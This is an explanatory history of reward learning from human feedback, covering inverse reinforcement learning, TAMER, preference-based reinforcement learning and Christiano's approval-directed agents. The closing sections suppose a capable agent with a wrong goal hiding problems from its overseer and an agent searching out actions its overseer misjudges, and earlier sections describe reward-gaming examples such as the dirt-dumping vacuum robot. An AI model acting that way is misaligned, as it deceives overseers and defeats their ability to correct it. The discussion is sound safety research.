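# Learning rewards from human feedback before Christiano et al. 2017

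## Learning from demonstrations and from good/bad signals, 2000 to 2013

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A programmer usually writes the rule that calculates the reward. Some goals are hard to express as a rule, so since about 2000 researchers have looked for ways to get the reward from people instead, using either their behavior or their judgments of the program's behavior. The best-known result is a 2017 paper in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs from human comparisons of short video clips.

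The learning program is the agent. At each step it observes a state (in chess, the position on the board), takes an action (a move) and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, and the agent learns to maximise the discounted return,

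$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. At $\gamma = 1$ a reward counts in full however late it arrives.

A reward function is misspecified if behaviour its author didn't want can maximise it. In an example from University of Minnesota lecture slides, a vacuum robot earns points for the dirt it sucks up, so its best policy is to suck up the dirt, dump it on the floor and suck it up again, forever. The example goes back to a footnote in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), in which the agent brings in a fresh load of dirt each morning. Russell and Norvig remark that it would be better to measure how clean the floor is, but weighing the dirt is easier.

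A person can convey a goal to an agent by writing a reward, demonstrating the behaviour, or judging the agent's own attempts.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied the reverse problem, which starts from the behaviour of someone who already acts well and finds the reward function that behaviour maximises.

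Stated this way, the problem has too many solutions. A reward of zero in every state fits any demonstration, because all policies earn the same return and are therefore optimal, but it is useless. Nonzero rewards are ambiguous too, since doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. Their heuristic was to choose, among the rewards that fit, one under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which the margin is zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward captures the demonstrator's actual goal.

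More data can reduce the ambiguity. Demonstrations in one setting are usually not enough to identify the reward up to an added constant, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, are enough if the demonstrator's choices include a certain kind of randomness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the reward as only partly identifiable from a policy. They add that any algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour needs a model of how behaviour follows from preferences, and that this relationship is very complex in people.

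Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to live with the ambiguity. Their motivating case was highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and a good deal else, and Abbeel and Ng remarked that although they could both drive competently, they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer has picked by hand:

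$$R(s) = w \cdot \varphi(s)$$

Here $\varphi(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the state, such as whether the car has just hit another or which lane it is in, and $w$ holds the unknown weights. For any policy $\pi$ one can then compute its feature expectations,

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\Big],$$

which record how much of each feature the policy runs into on average, with later steps counting for less. Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected return is just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$.

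This has a convenient consequence. If a learned policy's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then its return lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for *every* weight vector of length at most 1, including the true one. Nobody has to find out which weight vector is true. The algorithm works toward such a match:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
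2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise run ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward with those weights, add the resulting policy to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, the designer inspects the collected policies and picks one, or mixes several by drawing one at random at the start of each run. The procedure reproduces the expert's performance, but Abbeel and Ng stated that the weights it finds do not necessarily recover the expert's reward.

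They tried it in a driving simulator with fifteen features, five for the car's lane position and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Some styles were deliberately bad, so an algorithm with good driving built in would have failed the test. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible and scored 0.117 on the collision feature. The learned policy scored 0.133, under a reward with a positive weight on collisions. For the careful style, that weight was negative and the learned policy almost never crashed. The simulator had no true reward to score against, so they could judge only qualitatively that all five styles carried over. In a separate test on a large grid with a true reward, the method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than copying the expert's actions directly. Direct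 copying gives no guidance in states the expert never visited.

These methods guarantee that the agent will do about as well as the expert, which is of little use if the expert is poor. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, relaxed the need for a good expert. They modelled a demonstrator who chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta\, Q(s,a))$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the return available after that action and $\eta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. By estimating the reward and $\eta$ together, they obtained policies that did better than the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own reward. The model suits someone who makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but not someone with a consistently bad habit, which looks just like a preference in the data.

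It also depends on the features. The driving simulator had no pedestrians, but if it had, no weighting of those fifteen features could have penalized hitting them. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loss grows only in proportion to the part of the reward that the features leave out, and they noted that one feature per state-action pair would make any reward expressible. But the number of demonstrations their theorem requires grows slightly faster than the number of features, so using that many features would require many demonstrations. In practice, a designer who could not write the reward still had to list what it might depend on.

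### TAMER

Some tasks are too difficult for people to demonstrate. A robot may have more joints than a person can control through any simple interface, and flying even a simulated helicopter takes an expert. But a person who can't perform a task can often still tell whether the agent is doing it well.

Researchers had already trained agents on such judgements. Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, which learned from other users' rewards and punishments as if they were an ordinary reward. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) let a trainer reward an agent in a virtual kitchen. They added the trainer's signal to a reward from the environment so that the agent could keep learning when the trainer stopped giving feedback.

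W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, removed the environment's reward altogether. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, and again Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described an agent that learns only from a person who watches it and presses one key for good and another for bad. (The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.) The agent keeps a model $H(s,a)$, a prediction of the signal the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$. At each time step it does the following:

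1. It reads whatever signal the trainer has sent since the last step.
2. If there was one, it compares the signal with what $H$ predicted and adjusts $H$ to reduce the error.
3. It observes the new state, computes $H$ for each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The agent doesn't update its model when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone. It also doesn't explore by acting at random. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, the signal predicted for that action eventually drops below the signal predicted for some alternative, and the agent switches.

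Step 3 is unusual because the agent maximises only the next signal, with no sum over future signals, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, used chess to explain why. A typical written reward for chess gives nothing until the game ends, so the agent has to work out which of its many moves deserves the credit for a win. A human watching the game can call a move bad as soon as it happens, because the human has already thought about where it leads. If the signal already includes the long-term consequences, the agent doesn't need to add up future signals, and a hard reinforcement learning problem becomes supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples. Knox and Stone also granted that trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. They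 described the written reward as flawless but poor in information, and the human one as rich in information but flawed. The written reward is flawless only in the sense that it defines the task, which may not be the task its author had in mind.

Human reaction time complicates step 2. In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece per second, so each signal clearly belonged to one placement. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain the momentum to climb one of them, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and several actions had gone by before a trainer could press a key. Knox and Stone treated the delay as random. For Mountain Car they assumed that it was equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, and they gave each recent step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding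 to it. If a step happens to end exactly at the key press, the shares work out like this:

| Time before the key press | Overlap with the 0.2 to 0.6 second window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Each step's credit is its overlap with the window divided by the window's length of 0.4 seconds, and the credits sum to 1. The most recent step gets no credit because the trainer has not had time to react to it. The agent averages the features of the four steps, using the credits as weights, and updates $H$ as if the trainer had rated that average.

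Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents with TAMER. By the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game, while the fastest comparable published learner had needed about 120 games to reach 50. This comparison slightly overstates TAMER's speed, because each trainer had practised on two earlier runs that aren't counted. Methods that search directly over policies cleared far more lines than TAMER, reaching hundreds of thousands after several thousand games (586,103 in the best case). Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they did not think the agent could get any better. Knox and Stone suspected that their simple linear model and its step-by-step updates limited the agents' performance.

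Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents, and the comparison was closer. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well within three attempts and the other within twenty. On average, the TAMER agents reached the goal faster than the three-attempt version throughout. They beat the twenty-attempt version for the first five attempts, then roughly matched it. The agents with the five worst trainers ended up somewhat slower than the twenty-attempt version. Over all twenty attempts, the average TAMER agent still spent less total time reaching the goal than either version of Sarsa(λ). The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

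Agents trained on the human signal learned quickly at first but reached only modest final performance. In 2010 Knox and Stone combined the two sources by training an agent with human feedback first and then letting it learn from the written reward. Several of the combinations they tried in Mountain Car did better than either source alone, though this approach helps only on tasks where someone can write the reward.

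Other researchers used live signals without keeping a model of the trainer. Pilarski and colleagues (2011) used a person's feedback as the reward for training the controller of a prosthesis that responds to electrical signals from muscles. COACH, a method from 2017, treats each signal as a judgement of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour, and changes the policy accordingly. Cobot, Pilarski's controller and COACH learn only while a person is giving feedback. TAMER's model also stops improving when the trainer leaves, but a reinforcement learning algorithm can still train against it.

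### Summing future signals

An agent that maximises only the next signal learns what to do in each state but not what the task's goal is, so it can't plan another route if its usual path is blocked. If it instead maximises the sum of future signals, it could in principle learn that the goal is a good place to be and find its own way there, perhaps by a better route than the trainer knew.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone froze the models of $H$ learned from the nineteen Mountain Car trainers and used each as the reward function for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that made 4,000 attempts at the task. All nineteen agents ended with the worst possible score when $\gamma = 1$, and eighteen did when $\gamma = 0.99$. Yet each agent with $\gamma = 1$ collected more predicted human approval per attempt than the corresponding agent with $\gamma = 0$.

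The cause was that trainers tended to give more praise than blame: in earlier experiments, 45 of 46 had given more positive reward than negative in total. If an agent can go round in a circle and receive slightly more praise than blame on each lap, it collects more reward by circling forever than by reaching the goal, which ends the run. Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem. Discounting reduces the problem but does not remove it. A circuit worth 0.5 per step at $\gamma = 0.99$ has a return of $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, which may well exceed the return from any path to the goal. The reward was misspecified, as it was for the vacuum robot, but not because someone had written a careless rule. It came from people's sincere feedback, which the algorithm used in a way they had not intended.

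This result may partly reflect the agent these trainers had worked with, which maximised only the next signal, because people adapt to the learner they are training. A follow-up addressed this by having people train agents live in a small grid world, and agents that discounted the future heavily again did better.

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), then tried removing the penalty for finishing. Trainers recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The robot still returned to the start after reaching the goal, but the learning algorithm now treated its experience as continuous, so reaching the goal led to further praise. In a task without an end, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, so a trainer's general tendency to give positive rewards should do no harm. The results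 were consistent with this. Agents learned about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and those at $\gamma = 0.99$ were, as far as Knox and Stone knew, the first to learn successfully from human signals while giving substantial weight to the distant future.

The agents trained at $\gamma = 0.99$ had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone tested the agents that had mastered the route by starting them from ten cells outside it. Of the nineteen trained at $\gamma = 0.99$, eighteen reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, nine of the nineteen found a way around it, compared with one of fourteen at $\gamma = 0.9$ and none at lower values. The gap is large, though the agents may have differed in how much of the grid they had seen during training, which slightly weakens the comparison.

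The success depended on the grid being tiny. The agent could recompute the value of all 30 cells about forty times between moves, which would be infeasible in a much larger task. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm that mostly updates states near the agent's current position, as practical algorithms do, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They again suspected that the trainers' generous praise was the cause. Every value starts at zero and praise raises the values of places the agent has already visited, so the agent keeps returning to them.

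## Learning from comparisons of behaviour, 2011 to 2017

The trainers in Knox and Stone's experiments praised more than they blamed, and agents that added up the praise learned the wrong behaviour. Comparisons avoid this problem because a judge who likes everything still has to say which of two attempts is better. The bias towards praise applies to both attempts, so it cancels out. Preference-based reinforcement learning methods learn a policy from such judgements, without a written numerical reward.

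One of the first methods for learning from comparisons came out of swarm robotics, in which many small, cheap robots work together. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, pointed out that a designer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what each robot should do, and so can neither write a reward for an individual robot nor demonstrate its behaviour. Simulators don't help much, because the computation they need grows faster than the number of robots and because real robots differ slightly from one another. But the designer can still watch two attempts and say which is better.

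### Preference-based policy learning

The expert first ranks two starting policies. The method then repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks it against the earlier ones.
3. The algorithm fits a score to all the rankings so far.
4. The robot tries out new policies on its own, scores them, and picks one to demonstrate next.

The saving comes from step 4. In one experiment the robot tried 70 policies for each one it showed the expert.

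The algorithm scores a trajectory using a description of it. The policy was a neural network with 121 weights, which describe behaviour poorly because a tiny change in them can send the robot left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows. Akrour and colleagues therefore described the behaviour itself. At each step the robot records its sensor readings and motor commands. A record close to an existing cluster of records is assigned to that cluster, and any other record starts a new one. The description $\mu$ of a trajectory lists the share of time it spent in each cluster. This avoids the need to choose features by hand, which Abbeel and Ng did for driving, but the clusters can only reflect what the sensors pick up.

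The score is linear, $J(\mu) = w \cdot \mu$, and the algorithm looks for small weights that respect the rankings:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum \xi_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\mu_i - w\cdot\mu_j \ge 1 - \xi_{ij},\ \ \xi_{ij}\ge 0,$$

with one constraint for each pair in which the expert prefers $i$ to $j$. The slack $\xi_{ij}$ lets the fit fall short on a ranking, at a price set by $C$.

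Suppose there are two clusters, and the expert has seen trajectories with time shares (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) and prefers the second. Subtracting the first from the second gives (−0.5, 0.5), so with no slack the weights must satisfy $-0.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 \ge 1$. The smallest such weights are (−1, 1), which give the first trajectory a score of −0.6 and the second 0.4, a margin of exactly 1. From this one comparison, the algorithm has learned to reward time in the second cluster and penalise time in the first. Each weight works like a reward for a step spent in that cluster, which makes the score an early reward model, meaning a function fitted to human judgements and used in place of a written reward function. Adding 10 to both weights would raise both scores by 10 without changing the ranking, so the comparison doesn't determine how good either trajectory is in absolute terms.

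A cluster that appears in no demonstration has a weight of zero, so the score doesn't reward the robot for trying new behaviour. Akrour and colleagues therefore chose the next demonstration by $J(\mu) + \alpha E(\mu)$, where $E$ measures how far the trajectory differs from the most similar one the expert has already seen. The factor $\alpha$ rises when a demonstration improves on the previous one and falls otherwise.

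They tested the method on a robot crossing a maze with infrared sensors that reached only 6 cm, so everywhere away from the walls looked the same to it. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly, with no learned score. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned score cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 10. Fitting the score to the network's weights instead of the behaviour removed the advantage in the maze. In a tiny grid world, a method that only looked for novel behaviour found the best policy at about the 20th demonstration, against the 30th for their method, but in the maze it did worse than the search without a score.

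These experiments used a simulator for reproducibility, despite the emphasis on doing without one. The expert was also simulated. In the maze, it was a program that preferred whichever trajectory came closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

### Choosing the next trajectory

Thirty-nine demonstrations are still a lot for an expert to watch. *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning; Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept the same loop but changed how the robot chooses what to show. It used active query selection, which means choosing behaviours so that each answer is as useful as possible. The expert now compares each new trajectory only with the best so far, so each answer is a single bit.

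Many different weight vectors usually fit the answers to date. APRIL considers all of them and computes the expected utility of selection of a candidate trajectory $u$, given the best trajectory so far, $u^*$:

$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = E_w\big[\max(w\cdot u,\ w\cdot u^*)\big]$$

Suppose two equally likely weight vectors remain, and $u^*$ scores 0.4 under both. Candidate A scores 0.5 under both. Candidate B scores 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, so its average is also 0.5. If the expert rejects B, the robot can keep $u^*$. B is therefore worth (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 and A only 0.5, so APRIL shows the expert B. The rule favours risky candidates when little is lost if they fail, so it replaces the old exploration term without needing a separate factor to adjust.

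Averaging over every weight vector isn't feasible with many clusters, so APRIL fits two, one as if the candidate had won the comparison and one as if it had lost. It weights each by a rough estimate of how likely that outcome is.

Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on two small simulated tasks, Mountain Car and setting the dose of a cancer drug over 12 months. In the cancer task, the simulated expert preferred the treatment that ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. Inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's trajectory, found the best policy in its second iteration on the cancer task and, on average, in its seventh in Mountain Car. APRIL caught up after about 15 comparisons on each task. That is impressive given that 15 comparisons provide only 15 bits of information, though a human expert would have had to watch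 a complete trajectory for each comparison.

### Short clips and a hidden policy

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, instead asked an expert which of two short clips, starting from the same state, was better. In Mountain Car a clip lasted 10 steps. In a bicycle-balancing task it lasted 300, which is only a few seconds of riding.

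Their algorithm learns no reward at all. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like what that policy would have done from the same state. Let $d(\xi)$ be the expected distance between clip $\xi$ and the target policy's behaviour, added up step by step over states and actions. The probability that the expert prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_2)-d(\xi_1)}{\sigma}\right),$$

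where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the answers are. This is a probit model; the 2017 paper uses a similar S-shaped curve, the Bradley-Terry model. With $\sigma = 1$, the expert picks a clip at distance 2 over one at distance 3 about 84% of the time, but over one at distance 2.1 only about 54% of the time. So the model expects mistakes mainly on close calls. It also means that a clip which does well by an unfamiliar route counts as a bad one.

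The algorithm starts with only the assumption that the target policy's parameters are probably small. Each answer then shifts probability towards policies under which that answer was likely. No formula gives the resulting distribution, so the algorithm draws sample policies from it, using the distribution's slope to move towards more probable regions. It returns the most probable of the samples.

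Wilson and colleagues tried two rules for choosing questions. Query by disagreement draws a start state and two policies, and shows the expert the resulting clips if they differ enough. The 2017 paper also uses disagreement, but among several reward models. The other rule, expected belief change, generates a set of candidate pairs and estimates how much each possible answer would change the distribution over policies. It then selects the pair with the largest expected change. This takes roughly ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

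In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 chosen at random, because random pairs were often almost identical and comparing them gave little information. Selecting questions also helped a good deal in balancing a pole on a cart. It helped little in Acrobot, where a two-link robot swings up into a handstand, because 25 random questions were already enough. It also didn't help much with the bicycle. A bicycle falls from most positions whatever the rider does, so Wilson and colleagues started the clips only from nearly balanced ones, which made random pairs easy to tell apart. This required someone to know which start states were worth asking about, and that knowledge partly replaced the selection rules.

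Akrour and colleagues had already suggested at the end of their 2011 paper that an expert may like or dislike a fragment of a trajectory rather than the whole, and they returned to the idea in APRIL. They planned to keep showing long trajectories and have the algorithm work out which few fragments explained the judgement, but they left this for future work in both papers.

### Simulated experts and real ones

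The experts in these three papers' experiments were all simulated by programs, which answered from a hidden measure of success or, for Wilson and colleagues, from a hidden target policy. A program can answer thousands of questions, which allows many repeated runs, and researchers can use the hidden measure to check how good the learned policy is. But a simulated expert does not get bored or change its mind, so these were easier tests than TAMER's, which used real people. The expert that Wilson and colleagues built even made its mistakes according to the formula the learner assumed. Their results show that the method works if people judge in that way, but not whether they do.

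APRIL assumed that the expert never makes mistakes. When its creators moved to a real robot in 2013, they found that they could not ignore mistakes, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. They let the expert give a third answer, that the new trajectory was neither better nor worse, because early attempts are often equally bad.

In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013) used an e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a low-resolution camera. It had to reach a stationary robot whose lights were on, a simplified version of docking. They reduced the camera image by hand to 16 states, one for each combination of five distances and three directions, plus one for nothing in sight. They also served as the judges, activating the e-puck's front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse" after each demonstration of 80 time steps.

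In all five runs the robot reached its goal after five answers. In one run the judge mistakenly preferred a trajectory that had spent much less time at the goal. This single wrong answer raised the weight on "nothing in sight" above all the others, so the robot preferred to look away from its target, but its policy recovered after one more answer. Five runs of an easy task, judged by the people who designed the algorithm, are weak evidence about other users.

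To cope with such errors, Akrour and colleagues assumed that the judge is always right when the true difference in score exceeds some threshold $\delta$. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls linearly with the difference, reaching one half when the scores are equal. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the judge gets a difference of 0.25 right 75% of the time and a difference of 0.1 right 60% of the time. Because $\delta$ is unknown, the robot treats every value up to a maximum $M$ as equally likely, separately for each answer, so one large mistake can't permanently rule out the correct weights.

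Akrour and colleagues tested the effect of $M$ in a simulated grid world, varying both the simulated judge's actual reliability and the reliability the agent assumed. Unexpectedly, the same judge made more mistakes when the assumed reliability was lower. A low assumed reliability slows learning, so the agent keeps showing mediocre trajectories that are hard to tell apart, and the judge makes more errors on these close comparisons. The judge's actual reliability still had the larger effect on how fast the agent learned.

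Results were worse in another grid-world test in the companion paper, where only 75% of the runs had reached the target behaviour after 60 answers. Akrour and colleagues attributed this mostly to rough approximation in the algorithm. They also suspected that the simulated judge contributed, because it judged trajectories by how early they reached the goal and ignored whether the agent stayed there, which gave the agent little reason to stop exploring. If so, the judge was misspecified, as a reward function can be.

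In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) extended the approach to Nao, a humanoid robot that had to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. Over five runs, it needed an average of 10 comparisons with its possible poses divided into 13 states, and 24 with 20 states. They do not say who judged the Nao. In their other experiments, they simulated the users and the users' errors. There the method needed about two comparisons to balance a pole on a cart and 15 for the bicycle, while they put the figures for Wilson and colleagues' method at about 15 and 20. They credited the bicycle result to learning a score over trajectories, which took about a fifth as many parameters as learning the policy directly. They also returned to the idea of fragments, and imagined a robot that could ask whether the user disliked its dancing or its running.

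### Ranking actions

Another group was motivated by the arbitrariness of numerical rewards. When Zhao and colleagues first set up the cancer task in 2009, they gave a patient's death a reward of −60. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) used this as their example of a number that the algorithm needs but nobody can justify, whereas it is much easier to say that survival is better than death.

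The aim was to rank the actions available in a given state. Annotated chess games contain many judgements of this kind, with moves marked by symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. Judging a move is different from judging the position it leads to, because an excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat.

*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) presented a first version of the algorithm. From a given state, the algorithm tries each available action, follows the current policy to the end of the run, and ranks the actions by comparing the outcomes. After doing this in many states, it trains a model to rank the actions in any state, adopts the policy of always taking the top-ranked action, and repeats the process. The earlier method it was based on kept only the best action in each state and discarded the information about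 the rest.

Stochastic dominance, the rule that Fürnkranz and colleagues adopted, cannot rank every pair of policies. Suppose policy A leads to recovery, disability and death with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. It is better than policy B, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, because it has a higher chance of recovery and a lower chance of death. But policy C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, has a higher chance of both recovery and death than A, so the rule does not rank A against C. Choosing between them requires specifying how much worse death is than disability, which is the sort of number Fürnkranz and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

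Their algorithm also didn't learn from people. As Wilson and colleagues pointed out, it used a known reward function to decide which run had turned out better. It also needs to return to the same state to try each action, which is possible in a simulator but mostly not in the physical world.

### Learning without a model of the environment

Many of these methods required a model of the environment, meaning a way to predict which state follows from each action. *Programming by Feedback* estimated one for the Nao from 1,000 random moves and one for the pole on the cart from 33,000. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, objected that accurate models are often unavailable and hard to learn. Their algorithm does without one:

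1. It fits a linear reward model to the comparisons collected so far.
2. It uses that reward model to improve the policy.
3. It runs the new policy to collect ten more trajectories.
4. It picks from these the ones that the reward model rates highest and asks for a comparison with the best earlier ones.

In step 2 the algorithm recomputes the reward of every transition it has recorded, using the latest weights, so old experience stays useful even though the reward keeps changing. The algorithm also limits how far the new policy may move from the old one. A policy that changed too quickly would soon produce trajectories that all looked the same, and comparing them would teach the algorithm little.

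After the first round, the algorithm needed only one comparison for each set of ten trajectories. Wirth and colleagues found that it compared favourably with the best existing methods, including *Programming by Feedback*. The expert was again a program, which picked the trajectory with the higher total hidden reward.

By then there were enough methods to need sorting. Wirth, Akrour, Neumann and Fürnkranz did so in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, which distinguishes them by what the judge compares (actions, states or trajectories) and by what the algorithm learns (a policy, a model that ranks the options, or a numerical utility function, which plays the part of a reward model). The methods described here fall into place as follows:

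| Method | Compared | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based policy learning, 2011 | Whole trajectories | Utility function |
| Preference-based policy iteration, 2011 and 2012 | Actions in one state | Ranking of actions |
| APRIL, 2012 | Whole trajectories | Utility function |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Clips from one state | Distribution over policies |
| *Programming by Feedback*, 2014 | Whole trajectories | Utility function |
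| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Whole trajectories | Utility function |

Someone who compares two actions has to predict where each will lead. Comparing whole trajectories is easier for the person, who can see what happened, but the algorithm then has to determine which of many steps made the difference. Comparing short clips requires less prediction than comparing actions and leaves the algorithm fewer steps to consider than whole trajectories do.

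The four submitted the survey in December 2016, and it appeared in December 2017, six months after Christiano and colleagues first released their paper. That paper cites a shorter, preliminary survey that Wirth and Fürnkranz had published in 2013.

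## The AI safety case for learning from human judgement, 2014 to 2016

Knox, Akrour, Fürnkranz and their colleagues wanted easier ways to tell a machine what to do. Around 2014, some AI safety researchers became interested in human judgement because they feared that a very capable agent with a misspecified reward could do serious damage, and that its users might not notice in time.

### Approval-directed agents

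On 1 December 2014 Paul Christiano posted *Approval-directed agents*, an essay about an agent called Arthur and its overseer, a person called Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ E[\text{Hugh's rating of } a]$$

Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur acts on predictions of what Hugh would say. TAMER also acts on predicted human ratings of single actions, but it predicts a trainer's quick reaction rather than a considered opinion.

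In chess, an agent that maximises an outcome plays the move most likely to win, even if no human can see why the move is good. An approval-directed agent plays the move that its overseer, Hugh, would think is good. Christiano accepted that such an agent could miss winning moves because outcomes are hard to judge. For a powerful enough agent, the overseer might have to evaluate the entire future of the universe. He later gave the example of an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To judge the outcome, the overseer must know where the diamond is, but to judge the choice, the overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to contain it, given what the agent knows.

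Christiano also argued that designers of an approval-directed agent have to settle very little in advance. An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, whereas Arthur will change its reasoning, its design or even its overseer if Hugh would approve of the change. But the designers have to define the overseer correctly. If they accidentally specify someone else, that person might approve of actions that merely look reasonable to Hugh. Christiano thought this unlikely, since a failed attempt to specify Hugh probably wouldn't pick out another intelligent judge. He was more worried about agents that learn approval from examples, because an outsider might enter false ratings.

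Christiano also expected mistakes to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does lacklustre work, and Hugh soon notices unless he has approved of hiding it. By contrast, a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem. Knox and Stone's Mountain Car results give this argument some support, since generous praise ruined only the agents that added up future signals. However, those agents had no way to deceive anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about the more serious failures Christiano had in mind.

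Christiano planned to handle more capable agents by improving the agent and the overseer together. The agent, Arthur, could advise its overseer, Hugh, on how to judge better, or could oversee its own successor. For this to work, each overseer has to recognise real improvements and approve of them. This was a conjecture, and Christiano later wrote that as far as he knew nobody had studied the process.

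The main drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano replied that the imagined Hugh can take far longer over a decision than a real person could, with computers and assistants to help. He also argued that Hugh can judge much smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than its moves. If Hugh thinks carefully about each of billions of such choices, the whole system could be much smarter than he is.

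Hugh also has to rate actions by degrees. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to one that ends in collapse, and 0.995 to waiting, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting is now better, so Arthur waits. Christiano also suggested that Hugh rate actions by what was best given what Arthur knew, so that a lucky gamble scores badly. He thought Hugh should probably do both, which is easier if Hugh understands Arthur's reasoning.

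### Objections and replies

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur may have to decide which calculations to run, and it may choose them with the goal of predicting accurately. The agent would then have internal goals after all. Christiano replied that these internal decisions could also be approval-directed, so that Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. This can't apply to every step, since a program can't consult a prediction of Hugh before moving each number in memory, but Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs also rely on fixed instructions at the lowest level. Still, he said that probably the most important open question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent of this kind without internal goals.

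Hugh may also rate some actions highly because he misunderstands them, and an agent that searches for the highest rating may find those actions. Christiano again answered with internal approval, because Hugh would not approve of a search for his mistakes. One reader objected that this only moves the errors down a level. An overseer who is smarter than the process proposing the actions would catch more errors, but a long enough search will still find actions that the overseer misjudges.

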